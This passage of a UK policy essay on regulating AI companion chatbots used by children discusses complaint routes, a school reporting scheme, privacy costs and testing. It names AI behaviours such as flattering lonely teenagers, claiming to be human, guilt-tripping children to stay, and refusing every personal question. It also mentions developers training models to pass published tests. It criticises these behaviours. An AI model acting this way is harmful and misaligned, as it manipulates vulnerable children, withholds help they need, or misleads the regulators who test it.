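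| The Information Commissioner | Misuse of a child's data | Flattery may involve no misuse of data |
| The medicines regulator, the MHRA | A chatbot that claims to treat a mental health condition | Most companion apps make no such claim |

The Department for Education expects suppliers to have a formal complaints process that resolves safety problems quickly. For other apps, Ofcom invites complaints about "something you have seen on an online service, website or app". That wording fits a shocking image better than a month of friendly messages. The designated safeguarding lead should still report the app, because if the Online Safety Act covers it, several complaints might lead Ofcom to look at it.

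None of these routes exists to collect mild, similar cases from many schools and look for a common cause. Medicine has had such a system, the Yellow Card scheme, since the 1960s. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the MHRA without having to prove that a drug caused them. One report may mean nothing, but the MHRA can notice when hundreds of people on the same drug report the same problem.

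Schools could use something similar. A short form could record the app, the date, the pupil's age group and what worried staff, with no name and no transcript unless the family agreed. A regulator could then ask the developer for its test results or run its own tests. The date matters because developers change their models, and a cluster of reports in the weeks after an update could suggest that the update caused the problem. The reports would mainly help testers decide where to look. They would not show how common a problem was, since some schools would send many and others none.

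The reports would also have to reach the right regulator. The child-protection organisations that wrote to DSIT want Ofcom to be legally required to cooperate with other British regulators. They also want a statutory basis for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom works with three other regulators. The health regulator, the MHRA, is not a member. A complaint about a companion app that gives a depressed teenager bad advice could therefore go unhandled by both Ofcom and the MHRA, even if both took it seriously.

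### The costs of a wider category

Institutions that treated a model's tendencies as a safeguarding risk would have to look for them, most directly by reading children's conversations. The DfE standards already require school products to log what pupils type and report on their emotional engagement. Extending that to home use would give companies a record of children's most private worries. A gay teenager who is not ready to tell his family, or a girl who is afraid of her father, could have good reason to fear an automatic alert to parents.

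Institutions can widen the category of risk without adding surveillance. A tester can find out whether a model flatters lonely teenagers by using invented ones, without intruding on any real child's privacy. Companies need to examine real conversations only for other purposes, such as responding to someone in immediate danger. Lawmakers who didn't separate testing from monitoring would get more surveillance than they needed.

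Children could also lose help they value. DSIT accepts, for example, that a chatbot with a human persona can help a child practise a foreign language under supervision. A company that feared fines for emotional harm might make its chatbot refuse every personal question. That would reduce dependence, but a boy who typed that he couldn't cope might get a stock refusal and tell nobody else. Any test should therefore count unhelpful refusals as failures, as Arif and colleagues did.

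Strict rules could push some children towards worse products. When DSIT asked about age limits on VPNs, which disguise a user's location, many respondents warned that children would move to riskier services that ignored the law. The same could happen with companion apps. This risk is a reason to concentrate enforcement on the apps that children move to, while still regulating the popular ones.

Adding a fifth C for model behaviour would give every teacher more to read about a problem that teachers cannot fix. When the Department for Education (DfE) asked whether KCSIE was the right length, 29% of those with an opinion thought it was too long and 34% thought it was about right. A few examples under "contact", such as a chatbot that discourages a pupil from seeing friends, would help staff more and take up two or three lines. The DfE has said that it will use the consultation responses to set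 priorities, so it has an opportunity to add these examples.

McStay warns that a law against "companionship" or "emotional support" would be extremely hard to write, and that a well-funded developer could easily argue that its product fell just outside the law. A short list of forbidden behaviours would be easier to enforce than such vague terms. The list could start with claiming to be human, using guilt to stop a child from leaving, and discouraging the child from confiding in other people. Flattery would need a measurable limit rather than a ban, because some agreement is harmless and no developer can eliminate all of it.

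The cost of testing for these failures would hardly affect a large developer but might affect a small one. A regulator could reduce that cost by creating a shared set of test conversations with simulated children of different ages and publishing some of them. It would have to keep the rest secret and replace conversations regularly, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass the published ones without making it safer.
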